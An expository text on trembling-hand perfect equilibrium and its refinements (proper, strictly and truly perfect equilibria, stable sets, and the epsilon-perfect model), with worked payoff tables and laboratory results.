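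Small errors can also build up. In another of Rosenthal's games, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass, and backward induction has the first player end it at once. Rosenthal assumed that people choose the better option with probability 0.5 + 0.4D, up to a maximum of 1, where D is the difference in expected payoffs. At the last move, ending pays 11 and passing pays 10, so the player ends the game with probability 0.9. At the move before, the player gets 8 by ending and expects 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.3 by passing, so the probability of ending is 0.78. One move earlier, it is about 0.64. The chance of passing keeps growing at earlier moves, until players pass with certainty.

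Rosenthal thought the same effect could resolve the chain-store paradox. If the last entrant thinks the incumbent might fight, entering is less attractive, so the incumbent loses less by fighting the previous entrant. The effect grows from town to town and could deter most entrants. It disappears in Selten's limit, because the errors shrink to zero while the number of towns stays fixed.

### A mistake made on purpose

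When mistakes are possible, a player may want to imitate them. In this game, player 1 picks A, B or C. Picking A ends the game. Otherwise, player 2 learns only that player 1 did not pick A, then chooses X or Y.

| | Player 2 picks X | Player 2 picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks A | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Player 1 picks B | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 picks C | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |

The game at first seems to have no solution. Suppose player 1 intends to pick A and slips to B and C equally often. Player 2 should then pick Y, since a correct guess of B is worth twice as much as a correct guess of C. But if player 2 picks Y, player 1 can get 6 by picking C and passing it off as a slip. If player 1 does this often, player 2 should switch to X, and C then gives player 1 nothing.

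Now let every option have a small minimum probability t. Player 1 picks B with probability t, because A always earns more than B. Let c be the total probability of C. Player 2's expected payoff is c from X and 2t from Y. If c were below 2t, player 2 would pick Y as often as possible, and player 1 would then pick C far more often. If c were above 2t, player 2 would pick X as often as possible, and player 1 would then reduce the probability of C to t. So c = 2t. Player 1 must also be indifferent between A and C, which requires 3 = 6(1 − x), where x is the probability of X, so x = 1/2.

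With t = 0.01, player 1 picks A 97% of the time, B 1% and C 2%, and half of the C choices are deliberate. In the limit as t goes to zero, player 1 always picks A and player 2 still plans to toss a coin. The deliberate choices of C depend on the mistaken choices of B, because without them player 2 would know that any move other than A was C and would pick X.

Goeree and García-Pola object that some perfect equilibria survive only very specific trembles, because random trembles would give a strict preference to a player who is supposed to randomise. The objection is weaker in this game. Player 2 is indifferent only if C is exactly twice as likely as B overall, but the slips themselves need not have this ratio. As long as player 1 slips to C less than twice as often as to B, player 1's deliberate choices of C bring the overall ratio to two to one.

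### Doubts in the mind of an opponent

Trembles can also be interpreted without assuming that players make mistakes. In *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) treat a player's trembles as the other players' doubts about what that player will do. Each player has an ordered list of theories about the opponents' choices, and each theory is a probability distribution. The player compares options by their expected payoff under the first theory and uses each later theory only to break ties that remain. These beliefs are called lexicographic because words in a dictionary are ordered the same way.

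In the entry game, the incumbent's first theory might be that the entrant stays out, so the incumbent earns 2 whether it plans to fight or acquiesce. Its second theory is that the entrant enters. Acquiescing then earns more, so the incumbent plans to acquiesce. The incumbent is only declining to rule out entry completely, and the entrant makes no mistake.

Blume and colleagues proved that in two-player games, the perfect equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria that such beliefs can support, provided that every option of the opponent has positive probability in at least one theory. They illustrate the result with this game:

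| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| M | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

In the equilibrium (M, C), the row player's first theory is that the column player picks C, so M and B both earn 2. If the second theory is that the column player picks L, M is better because it earns 1 and B earns 0. If the second theory is R, B is better. The equilibrium is therefore perfect, but it requires the row player to consider L at least as likely as R, and the column player to consider T at least as likely as B.

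Giving the theories C, L and R the weights 1 − r, r(1 − r) and r² turns them into trembles. M's expected advantage over B is then r(1 − r) − r² = r(1 − 2r), which is positive for every r between 0 and 1/2. Blume and colleagues show that, in finite games, one can always translate between lexicographic beliefs and sequences of trembles in this way.

This reading also explains why a sequential equilibrium can contain a weakly dominated strategy, while a perfect equilibrium of the payoff table cannot. In a sequential equilibrium, players use their secondary theories only when events contradict their first theory. Players with lexicographic beliefs always use their secondary theories to break ties between strategies that do equally well under the first.

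In *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality*, Halpern and Moses (2016) give such characterisations of perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibrium. So perfection does not have to presuppose that anyone is actually irrational.

With three or more players, however, the assumptions behind Selten's definition are harder to defend. Two players must have the same doubts about a third, and a player's doubts about different opponents must be independent. Slips of the hand might plausibly satisfy both conditions, since they are facts about the person who slips, but private doubts need not. In the earlier game, where two opponents each keep or slip, a second theory that they slip together would justify B, which Selten's definition excludes.

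Lexicographic beliefs don't capture Rosenthal's worry either. If player 1's first theory is that player 2 will take the dollar, relying on player 2 is better than any sure sum below a million. Player 1's secondary theories represent infinitely small doubts, which can only break ties, so they cannot outweigh even a one-dollar difference.

### The cost of control

Players may also tremble because they could prevent mistakes but don't find it worthwhile to prevent them all. In van Damme's model of control costs, a player gives up some payoff to make a mistake less likely, and the amount grows steeply as the probability of the mistake approaches zero. This resembles Rosenthal's second reason, that careful analysis may not be worth the effort.

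A logarithmic cost makes the idea concrete. Suppose option k has expected payoff uₖ and the player chooses its probability sₖ to maximise

Σₖ sₖuₖ + c · Σₖ ln sₖ

where c is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, so the player never eliminates an option entirely. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one option to another must gain nothing. This means that uₖ + c/sₖ has the same value λ for every option, and therefore

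sₖ = c / (λ − uₖ)

When c is small and one option is best, λ is just above that option's payoff. The probability of a mistake is then roughly c divided by the payoff it loses, so a mistake that loses twice as much is about half as likely.

In the game with two products, an entrant facing an incumbent who fights gets 2 by staying out, 1 by entering with the strong product and 0 by entering with the weak one. With logarithmic control costs, an entrant who means to stay out enters with the strong product about twice as often as with the weak one. The incumbent should then acquiesce even if fighting a weak product would earn it 2. So control costs rule out (stay out, fight), although it is trembling-hand perfect in the payoff table.

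According to *Player-Compatible Learning and Player-Compatible Equilibrium*, a class of "regular" control costs keeps the probabilities of all mistakes at the same order of magnitude as they approach zero. But in Myerson's proper equilibrium, a mistake that loses more payoff becomes infinitely less likely than one that loses less. Control-cost models derive trembles from rational choice, but their predictions depend on a cost function that the modeler has to specify.

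### Doubts about payoffs

The remaining explanation for a deviation is that the deviator's payoffs differ from those in the model. In *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987) asked which equilibria could be justified by even arbitrarily small doubts about payoffs.

In an example in their style, the empty threat in the entry game becomes credible. Suppose there is a small probability that a price war would enlarge the market, in which case entry gives the entrant 3 whether or not the incumbent fights, and gives the incumbent 2 if it fights and 1 if it acquiesces. Only the entrant knows whether a price war would have this effect. Consider an entrant who enters only if it would, and an incumbent who always fights entry. The incumbent infers from entry that a price war would enlarge the market, so it prefers to fight. Otherwise the entrant stays out,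 because entering would give it 0. Each firm is playing its only best reply, however small the probability. As the probability goes to zero, play approaches (stay out, fight), which is not even subgame perfect in the original game.

Here the entrant knows more about the incumbent's payoffs than the incumbent does. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that when a player can know more about an opponent's payoffs than the opponent does, small doubts about payoffs can justify every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. If players have private information only about their own payoffs, and that information is independent across players, the doubts justify roughly the equilibria that are perfect in the payoff table. If the information can be correlated, the result resembles perfection with correlated trembles.

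The middle case rules out the threat in the ordinary entry game, since an incumbent who knows its own payoffs knows that fighting is a mistake. But it can justify (stay out, fight) in the tree of the game with two products. Selten's independent slips ruled it out there because a slip at the first move is no evidence about the second, but an unusual payoff can explain both moves. If a few entrants profit from the weak product, an incumbent that sees entry will infer that it is probably facing one of them, and it does better to fight a weak product.

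The game in which player 1 stops or continues shows another difference. Suppose both players get 2 if player 1 stops, and that with a small probability ε, player 1 only wants to hurt player 2. van Damme shows that in equilibrium a hostile player 1 always continues, an ordinary one continues with probability 2ε/(1 − ε), and player 2 stops half the time. Two out of three people who continue as player 1 are ordinary players imitating hostile ones, much as player 1 imitated mistakes by picking C. Without this doubt about player 1's motives, subgame perfection requires player 2 always to continue. Player 1 nearly always stops in both cases, but player 2's plan differs however small ε becomes.

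Van Damme concludes that if a model is incomplete, we cannot tell which equilibria to reject without knowing what it leaves out. Kohlberg and Mertens preferred to assume that the game tree already contains everything relevant, including any probability of error. On that assumption, real mistakes belong in the tree as chance moves with their actual probabilities, and there is no reason to let those probabilities go to zero.

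### Players who settle for almost the best

All these readings assume that players respond to a tremble, a doubt or a cost even when it is tiny. Jackson, Rodriguez-Barraquer and Tan (2012), in *Epsilon-equilibria of perturbed games*, studied approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. They proved that for any equilibrium of a game and any sequence of small changes to the game, some sequence of approximate equilibria of the changed games converges to the original equilibrium. Selecting equilibria by perturbing the game, as Selten does, is therefore not robust to slight departures from best replies.

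In the entry game, if the entrant enters by mistake with probability t, planning to fight lowers the incumbent's expected payoff by t. An incumbent who ignores losses of up to 0.01 can therefore keep the plan if t is at most 1%. The incumbent can still keep it as the tolerance and t both shrink to zero, as long as the tolerance never falls below t.

The loss from fighting is small only because the incumbent weighs it before knowing whether anybody will enter. If the incumbent decides after seeing entry, it loses 1 by fighting, however rare entry was, and a tolerance of 0.01 no longer sustains the threat.

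## Which trembles should count

Selten's definition accepts an equilibrium if at least one sequence of trembles supports it. Myerson thought this lets in equilibria that depend on implausible mistakes. Other critics thought one sequence was not enough, since the players may not make the particular mistakes that support the equilibrium.

### Costly and cheap mistakes

Myerson illustrated the problem in 1978 with a game that Dán reproduces:

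| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −9, −9 |
| M | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −7, −7 |
| B | −9, −9 | −7, −7 | −7, −7 |

Without B and R, (M, C) is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can get more than 0 by switching alone. But T then weakly dominates M, and L weakly dominates C, so only (T, L) is perfect.

Adding B and R makes (M, C) perfect, even though both options are dominated. B never earns the row player more than M does, and it earns less unless the column player picks R. C dominates R in the same way for the column player. Suppose the column player means to pick C but slips to L with probability x and to R with probability y. The row player then expects x − 9y from T and −7y from M, so M is at least as good as T whenever y is at least x/2. B earns about −7 and is never worth choosing. The game is symmetric, so the same trembles by the row player justify C.

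These trembles are odd for the column player. Against an opponent who nearly always picks M, slipping to L barely lowers the column player's payoff, while slipping to R lowers it by about 7. As van Damme summarises the argument, players will try harder to prevent the more harmful mistake, so it should occur much less often.

Myerson's remedy requires players to choose worse options much less often than better ones. A completely mixed profile is epsilon-proper if, whenever option a earns a player less than option b, the player picks a at most ε times as often as b. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such profiles as ε goes to zero. Every epsilon-proper profile is also epsilon-perfect, because an inferior option has at most ε times the probability of the best one. Every proper equilibrium is therefore perfect.

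In an epsilon-proper profile close to (M, C), L gives the column player a higher payoff than R, so y is at most εx. If ε is below 1/2, T is then better for the row player than M. The row player must therefore pick M at most ε times as often as T, so the profile cannot be close to (M, C). The only proper equilibrium is (T, L). For ε = 0.1, there is an epsilon-proper profile in which each player chooses their three options with probabilities of about 0.901, 0.090 and 0.009.

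Every finite game has a proper equilibrium, which can again be proved with Nash's theorem. Suppose that, for a fixed ε, each player chooses an order of preference among their options. With three options, the order determines a mixed strategy whose probabilities are in the ratio 1 : ε : ε². Treating the orders as pure strategies gives an ordinary finite game, which has a Nash equilibrium. No order used in that equilibrium puts a worse option ahead of a better one, because swapping the two would raise the player's payoff. The worse option therefore has at most ε times the probability of the better one in every order the player uses, and so in any mixture of those orders. This gives an epsilon-proper profile for each ε, and some sequence of these profiles converges to a proper equilibrium as ε goes to zero. Goeree and García-Pola use the same construction with ε above zero as a model of behaviour.

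### Why the ranking is so sharp

It is a strong assumption that a worse mistake becomes infinitely less likely than a less harmful one. In 2021, Goeree and Philippos Louis proposed a weaker rule, under which the worse mistake only has to be less likely. That rule does not solve Myerson's problem. If each player slips to the third option 0.6 times as often as to the first, the worse mistake is less likely, as the rule requires, but (M, C) is still perfect.

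A stricter fixed ratio would work in that game but fail in others. Consider the game with two products again, and suppose that fighting a weak product earns the incumbent 4:

| | Incumbent fights | Incumbent acquiesces |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Enters with strong product | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Enters with weak product | 0, 4 | 0, 1 |

If an entrant who means to stay out has probability t of entering by mistake with a strong product and probability w of entering by mistake with a weak one, the incumbent expects 4w from fighting and t + w from acquiescing. Fighting is better if w is more than a third of t. Under logarithmic control costs, weak entry is about half as likely as strong entry, so (stay out, fight) survives. Properness requires w/t to go to zero, which eliminates this equilibrium. For any other fixed ratio of w to t, (stay out, fight) would also survive if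 the 4 were replaced by a large enough number.

Properness gives the right answer if the entrant picks its product after deciding to enter, because an incumbent that sees entry should expect the strong product. More generally, in every game tree with the same payoff table, each proper equilibrium has the same outcome as some sequential equilibrium, which a milder ranking of mistakes can't guarantee.

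But if firms enter by mistake with weak products half as often as with strong ones, an incumbent that must commit in advance should plan to fight, and properness is a bad guide. *Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) objects that Myerson's players have a passive role, so nothing justifies assuming that severe mistakes are so much rarer than harmless ones.

The assumption is easier to accept as a description of beliefs. Blume and colleagues showed that lexicographic beliefs can support proper equilibria as well as perfect ones. According to *A Finite Characterization of Perfect Equilibria* (2021), proper equilibria also require players to consider an opponent's better replies infinitely more likely than worse ones. Such a player expects an opponent who departs from the equilibrium to still care about payoffs, and doesn't need to know how often people make mistakes.

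Laboratory evidence on properness is mixed. Goeree and García-Pola tested several symmetric games with three options, R, B and Y, and collected 56 choices in each of the three games described here. In one, R was a perfect equilibrium only if players were more likely to make the mistake that lowered their payoff more, and 91% of choices were the proper equilibrium, B. In another, only 20% of choices were the proper equilibrium, while 77% were a perfect equilibrium that was not proper. The third game had three symmetric equilibria, all proper, so properness could not explain why 91% of choices were Y.

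### An equilibrium supported by a single curve

Kim (2014), in *Refinements of Perfect Equilibria*, makes the opposite complaint, that Selten's definition picks out a sequence of trembles that supports the equilibrium while "ignoring all the negative information from unfavorable sequences". Properness restricts which sequences are allowed, but it still requires only one that supports the equilibrium.

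Goeree and García-Pola's game G1 shows how little support this can provide. Three players each choose R, B or Y, and the game is the same from every player's position. It has two symmetric Nash equilibria. In one, everybody chooses R, and in the other, everybody chooses B with probability 1/3 and Y with probability 2/3.

The first equilibrium is strict, so R remains the best reply to a whole region of beliefs around it. The mixed equilibrium needs players who are exactly indifferent between B and Y. Suppose a player expects each opponent to choose R, B and Y with probabilities r, b and y. The player is indifferent between B and Y, and prefers both to R, on the curve

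(2r + 2b − y)² = 2r(3b − r)

This is an ellipse inside the triangle of possible beliefs, and it touches the edge r = 0 at the mixed equilibrium. A sequence of beliefs that moves along the ellipse towards that point makes the equilibrium perfect.

Only beliefs on the curve support mixing. If r is 0.01, b must be about 0.280 or about 0.373. The equilibrium value of 1/3 no longer works, so opponents who occasionally choose R must also change how often they choose B, by several times as much as they tremble. If trembles were random, the chance that beliefs would fall exactly on the curve would be zero, and the player would strictly prefer a single option. In the laboratory, subjects chose R in 90% of 135 choices, B in 6% and Y in 4%.

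### Surviving every tremble

The obvious response is to require an equilibrium to survive all small trembles. Kim compares two definitions of this requirement from 1981. Akira Okada called an equilibrium strictly perfect if, for every sequence of minimum probabilities that goes to zero, the perturbed games have equilibria that converge to it. Kohlberg called an equilibrium truly perfect if, for every sequence of completely mixed profiles that converges to it, each player's equilibrium strategy is a best reply to every profile from some point on.

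These definitions replace "some sequence" with "every sequence" in two equivalent forms of Selten's definition. The resulting stronger definitions are not equivalent. Kim proves that every truly perfect equilibrium is strictly perfect and that the converse is false.

Matching pennies shows the difference between strictly perfect and truly perfect equilibria. Two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both toss a fair coin. Small minimum probabilities don't prevent them from doing this, so the equilibrium is strictly perfect. But if one player is even slightly more likely to choose heads, the other has a strict preference and should not toss a coin, so the equilibrium is not truly perfect.

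The mixed equilibrium of G1 fails Kohlberg's test for the same reason, but perturbed games have equilibria near it. If all three players must choose R at least 1% of the time, they choose B about 37.3% of the time in one equilibrium and about 28.0% in another. As the shared minimum shrinks, both equilibria approach the original mixture. Such trembles therefore shift the equilibrium but don't eliminate it, provided that the players can adjust their intentions and expect each other to do so.

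Goeree and García-Pola's objection is strongest when players form their own imprecise beliefs about how others will tremble. But applying it to every game would rule out the only equilibrium of matching pennies. Their S(epsilon) sets avoid this problem by excluding a thin set of predictions only if the same game has a thicker one.

Kohlberg's requirement implies properness, but Okada's does not. Kim cites a 1996 example by Dries Vermeulen and Mathijs Jansen of a strictly perfect equilibrium that isn't proper.

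Some equilibria meet both requirements easily. Acar and Meir (2020), in *Distance-based Equilibria in Normal-Form Games*, show that a pure equilibrium is truly perfect if every player's option remains a best reply within some fixed margin of error. Strict equilibria, such as (enter, acquiesce) in the entry game, have such a margin.

But some games have no strictly perfect equilibrium, and therefore no truly perfect one. In a version of one of van Damme's examples, player 1 can stay out or play matching pennies with player 2. Player 1 wants their choices to match, and player 2 wants them to differ.

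| | Player 2 plans heads | Player 2 plans tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stays out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 enters with heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 enters with tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Player 1 always stays out, because entering earns at most 1, so player 2's plan matters only if player 1 enters by mistake. If player 1 slips to heads more often than to tails, player 2's only best reply is tails, and if slips to tails are more common, it is heads. Player 2's plan therefore converges to always playing tails in sequences of the first kind and to always playing heads in sequences of the second, so no single plan is the limit in both cases.

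Almost every payoff table has only regular equilibria, which are strictly perfect, but this one has the kind of tie that game trees create.

### From single equilibria to sets

Kohlberg and Mertens concluded in 1986 that a theory should recommend a set of equilibria rather than a single one. In this game, a set is enough to predict the outcome, since player 1 stays out in every equilibrium in it, whatever player 2 plans. More generally, the Nash equilibria of any finite game form finitely many connected sets. For almost all payoffs at the end points of a game tree, all equilibria in the same set lead to the same outcome, so a theory that recommends one of these sets still predicts the outcome.

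Their other arguments also favor sets. Staying out strictly dominates both ways of entering, so if player 2 assumes that player 1 will not use dominated strategies, the result depends on which strategy player 2 rules out first. Ruling out entering with heads first leaves only entering with tails, so player 2 should plan heads, whereas player 2 should plan tails after ruling out tails first.

They also thought that adding a mixture of existing strategies to the table should make no difference, because players can already randomise. Suppose we add an option for player 1 to stay out with probability 1/2 and otherwise enter with heads. It earns player 1 an average of 1.5 if player 2 plans heads and 1 if player 2 plans tails. Against this option, player 2 gets an average of 1 by planning heads and 1.5 by planning tails.

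In the original tree, player 1 decides whether to stay out before the matching game starts. The subgame after entry is ordinary matching pennies, so player 2 must plan to choose each side half the time. If the coin-toss option is placed inside that subgame, player 2 must always plan tails. Any chance of player 2 choosing heads would make the coin toss player 1's only best reply within the subgame, and player 2 would then strictly prefer tails. The mirror image of the new option would make player 2 always plan heads, and coins with other odds produce every plan in between.

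A theory that treats all these games as equivalent and includes a subgame perfect equilibrium of each must allow all of player 2's plans.

Kohlberg and Mertens defined a stable set as a minimal closed set of equilibria such that every perturbed game with small enough trembles has an equilibrium close to some member of the set. Minimal means that no closed proper subset has the same property. A stable set always exists, because the set of all Nash equilibria has the property and contains a minimal closed subset that also has it. The full set has the property because equilibria of perturbed games converge only to Nash equilibria as the trembles shrink. A strictly perfect equilibrium is a stable set with one member.

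This definition turned out to remove too much. In the matching game with an outside option, two plans, always heads and always tails, are enough to deal with all trembles. The stable set therefore contains just these two and leaves out the even split, which is the only subgame perfect plan in the original tree.

Mertens later refined the definition to correct such failures. Under his definition, every stable set is connected, contains a proper equilibrium and has no weakly dominated strategies. It also stays the same when one adds mixtures to the payoff table as extra options. Together, these properties restore every plan for player 2 in this game.

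### What the larger set of trembles rules out

Stable sets can contain many equilibria, but testing against all trembles can reject equilibria that Selten's definition accepts. For example, in the earlier game with two meeting places, player 1 can end the game at the start, which gives each player 2. If the game continues, meeting gives players 1 and 2 payoffs of 3 and 1 at the first place, or 1 and 3 at the second. In one perfect equilibrium, player 1 ends the game because both players would otherwise go to the second place.

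Suppose player 1 means to take the 2 but slips to the first place with probability f and to the second with probability g. Player 2 expects f from going to the first place and 3g from going to the second. Selten's definition requires only one sequence of trembles, so f can be below 3g, which justifies player 2 in going to the second place. Stability also considers trembles with f above 3g. Player 2 then goes to the first place, so player 1 gives up the 2 and gets 3. These perturbed games therefore have no equilibrium close to any equilibrium in which player 1 takes the 2. The only stable set consists of the strict equilibrium in which player 1 gives up the 2 and both go to the first place. Considering every pattern of trembles thus leads to forward induction, which player 2 could ignore under independent trembles.

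Forward induction can also lead to strange conclusions. Suppose there is no option worth 2, but player 1 can publicly destroy one unit of their own payoff before the players choose a meeting place. Destroying a unit and going to the second place earns player 1 at most 0, which is less than they can secure by destroying nothing and randomising between the places. If player 2 sees player 1 destroy a unit, player 2 should therefore expect player 1 at the first place and go there too, which leaves player 1 with 2. Destroying nothing and going to the second place earns player 1 at most 1, so player 2 should also expect player 1 at the first place if nothing is destroyed. Player 1 therefore gets 3 without destroying anything, merely because they could have, and this is the only stable outcome.

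Van Damme finds this story unconvincing. Its conclusion is that a rational player 1 never destroys anything, so a player 2 who sees it happen has little reason to keep treating player 1 as rational. The stable set does not depend on that step, because it includes plans in which player 2 responds to the destruction by going to the second place.

Stable sets are also harder to characterise. *A Finite Characterization of Perfect Equilibria* replaces Selten's infinite sequences with finitely many conditions and extends the method to proper equilibrium. In 2021 it listed a similar result for stable sets as an important open problem.

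## The epsilon-perfect model

Perfect equilibrium and other refinements based on vanishing trembles select from a game's Nash equilibria, so they cannot explain choices that are far from all of them. Goeree and García-Pola ran a two-player game with three options, R, B and Y, whose only symmetric Nash equilibrium has both players choosing R. Subjects chose R in 7% of 120 choices and B in 71%.

The epsilon-perfect model keeps Selten's perturbed game but holds the probability of a tremble above zero instead of letting it shrink to zero, so players have to allow for mistakes that really happen. In Rosenthal's example, player 1 can take a sure sum or rely on player 2 for $1 million. In Selten's limit, player 1 should rely on player 2 whenever the sure sum is below $1 million. But if player 2 makes a mistake one time in eleven, relying on player 2 is worth about $909,000 on average, so player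 1 should prefer a sure $950,000.

### A separate tremble for each option

Selten's minimum probabilities confine each player to a smaller simplex inside the full one. Goeree and García-Pola describe the same shape by its corners, or vertices. A player with K options has a tremble εⱼ for each option j. At corner k, the player means to choose option k, chooses every other option j with probability εⱼ, and gives option k the rest:

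μₖ = (ε₁, …, εₖ₋₁, 1 − Σⱼ≠ₖ εⱼ, εₖ₊₁, …, ε_K)

For example, trembles of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give the corners (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The player may use any corner or any mixture of the corners.

Finite trembles must satisfy a condition that vanishing ones meet automatically. With trembles of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, the first corner would be (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), so a player who meant to choose the first option would choose the third more often. Goeree and García-Pola rule this out by requiring that no option be more likely than the intended one. Equivalently, the largest and smallest trembles may differ by at most 1 − Σεⱼ, the probability that remains after every option has received its tremble. The first example meets this condition, since 0.4 remains and the trembles differ by at most 0.2, but the second does not, since only 0.35 remains and they differ by as much as 0.45.

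An epsilon-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player must choose a strategy from their smaller simplex. One always exists, because we can treat the corners of each smaller simplex as pure strategies, and the existence proof for perturbed games then works for trembles of any size.

In this general form, the definition has one free number for every option of every player. The entry game therefore has four free numbers, one for each of its four options, but an experiment on it measures only two frequencies, how often entrants enter and how often incumbents fight. To get sharper predictions, Goeree and García-Pola reduce all the trembles to one number.

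### One number for all trembles

In the epsilon-perfect model, each inferior option is ε times as likely as the single best one, where ε is between 0 and 1 and is the same for all players. The best option has weight 1 and the K − 1 others have weight ε each. Dividing by the total weight turns these into probabilities, so the corners of the smaller simplex are the permutations of

(1, ε, …, ε) / (1 + (K − 1)ε)

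With three options, ε = 1/2 gives corners such as (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and ε = 0.05 gives corners such as about (0.91, 0.045, 0.045). At ε = 1 the corners all meet at the centroid, so every player chooses uniformly at random. At ε = 0 the corners are the pure strategies, so the player can use the full simplex.

The model is Selten's perturbed game with the same minimum probability for each of a player's options:

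η = ε / (1 + (K − 1)ε)

Every corner gives each option at least η, and so does every mixture of corners. To show that nothing else is missing, take any strategy s that gives each option at least η, and assign corner k the weight

wₖ = (sₖ − η) / (1 − Kη)

These weights are never negative and add up to 1. The resulting mixture of corners gives option k the probability η + (1 − Kη)wₖ, which equals sₖ. (At ε = 1 there is only one strategy, so there is nothing to show.)

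Under the same expression, the player lapses with probability Kη, picking an option uniformly at random, and otherwise follows the intended strategy w.

The number ε is therefore not an error rate. How often a player chooses an inferior option also depends on how many options there are, as these figures for ε = 0.1 show:

| Number of options | Probability of each inferior option | Probability of any inferior option | Chance of a lapse |
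|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.182 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.071 | 0.286 | 0.357 |
| 11 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.550 |

A player who lapses may still pick the best option by luck, so the last column is higher than the one before it.

One could instead hold the chance of a lapse constant across games. If that chance is 18.2%, a player with eleven options would choose an inferior one about 17% of the time instead of half the time. If all players have the same number of options, the two assumptions give the same predictions with different parameters. They differ when one applies an estimate from a game with two options to a game with eleven. It isn't obvious that a longer list of bad options should make people so much worse at choosing the good one.

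### What is new in the model

Earlier work has also solved games with equal minimum probabilities. *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2017) describes a uniform minimum on every move in a game tree as the simplest form of perturbation and uses it to approximate Selten's concept. A smaller minimum is better for that purpose because the goal is the limit as the minimum approaches zero.

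Earlier models also included lasting errors. According to the Caltech magazine Engineering & Science (1994), Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey included a random-error function in their model of the centipede game, in which players take turns claiming a growing pot or passing it on. In 1995 they introduced quantal response equilibrium, which also has a parameter that researchers estimate from data.

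Goeree and García-Pola extend Selten's approach by holding ε fixed and estimating it as a feature of how people play. Berninghaus and colleagues used urns with minimum probabilities of 1/27, 1/9 and 1/3, which correspond to ε = 1/26, 1/8 and 1/2. The epsilon-perfect model has no urn, and its estimate of ε is the value that makes the observed choices most likely.

### Better responses

A better response is the best strategy in the smaller simplex. Let uⱼ be the expected payoff of option j against the other players' strategies, trembles included. Corner k then earns

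η · Σⱼ uⱼ + (1 − Kη) · uₖ

The first term is the same at every corner, so for ε below 1 the best corner is the one that favours the option with the highest expected payoff. If a single option is best, the player chooses it with probability 1/(1 + (K − 1)ε) and each other option with probability η.

Goeree and García-Pola use the word "better" because the strategy includes options that would be suboptimal in the original game. The term has another meaning in work on quantal response equilibrium. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, use it for choices in which errors are less likely the more they reduce the player's payoff. In the epsilon-perfect model, all options other than the best are equally likely, however much they reduce the payoff.

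When several options tie for best, any mixture of their corners is a best response. Each inferior option still has probability η, and the tied options share the rest in any proportion that gives each at least η. Suppose there are three options and ε = 0.2, so that η = 1/7. If two options tie for best and the player splits evenly between them, each has probability 3/7, and the inferior option is a third as likely as either. An inferior option is exactly ε times as likely as a best one only when the player uses a single corner.

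An equilibrium of the model is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Players respond to what the others actually do, including their mistakes, and not just to what the others intend.

When an equilibrium depends on a tie, deliberate choices can hide the trembles completely. Consider matching pennies with one changed payoff:

| | Player 2 picks heads | Player 2 picks tails |
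|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks heads | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 picks tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, player 1 picks heads half the time and player 2 picks heads a third of the time, which makes both players indifferent. The epsilon-perfect model predicts the same frequencies for every ε up to 1/2. At ε = 0.2, for instance, player 2 picks heads by lapse with probability 1/6. Player 2 has no lapse two-thirds of the time and picks heads on a quarter of those occasions, which adds another 1/6 and brings the total to 1/3.

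Data that match these frequencies would therefore fit every ε from 0 to 0.5 equally well. The choices depend on the size of the trembles only when ε is above 1/2. Player 2 must then pick heads more than a third of the time, so player 1 strictly prefers heads and player 2 strictly prefers tails. At ε = 2/3, for example, each picks their preferred side 60% of the time.

### The entry game with lasting mistakes

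In the entry game, both firms get 2 if the entrant stays out. If it enters, both get 0 in a price war, but if the incumbent acquiesces, the entrant gets 3 and the incumbent gets 1. Each firm has two options. Unless it is indifferent between them, it plays the intended one with probability 1/(1 + ε) and the other with probability ε/(1 + ε).

For every positive ε, the entrant enters with positive probability, so acquiescing is the incumbent's only best response. The incumbent therefore fights only by mistake, with probability ε/(1 + ε).

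The entrant earns 2 by staying out. Entering earns 3 when the incumbent acquiesces, for an average of 3/(1 + ε). The two options are equally good at ε = 1/2. When ε is below 1/2, entering is better, and the entrant stays out only by mistake, with probability ε/(1 + ε). When ε is above 1/2, the entrant tries to stay out and succeeds with probability 1/(1 + ε). At ε = 1/2, the entrant is indifferent and may stay out with any probability the trembles allow, from 1/3 to 2/3.

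| ε | Incumbent fights if the entrant enters | Entrant stays out | Probability of a price war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

At ε = 2/3, the entrant usually stays out because the incumbent fights by mistake so often that entering earns only 1.8 on average. The entrant also stays out in the Nash equilibrium that Selten rejected, but there it does so because the incumbent plans to fight.

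The trembles can also be built into the payoffs. For ε = 2/3, each firm does what it means to do 60% of the time, which gives these expected payoffs, with the entrant's first:

| | Incumbent means to fight | Incumbent means to acquiesce |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant means to stay out | 1.68, 1.36 | 1.92, 1.44 |
| Entrant means to enter | 1.52, 1.04 | 1.88, 1.16 |

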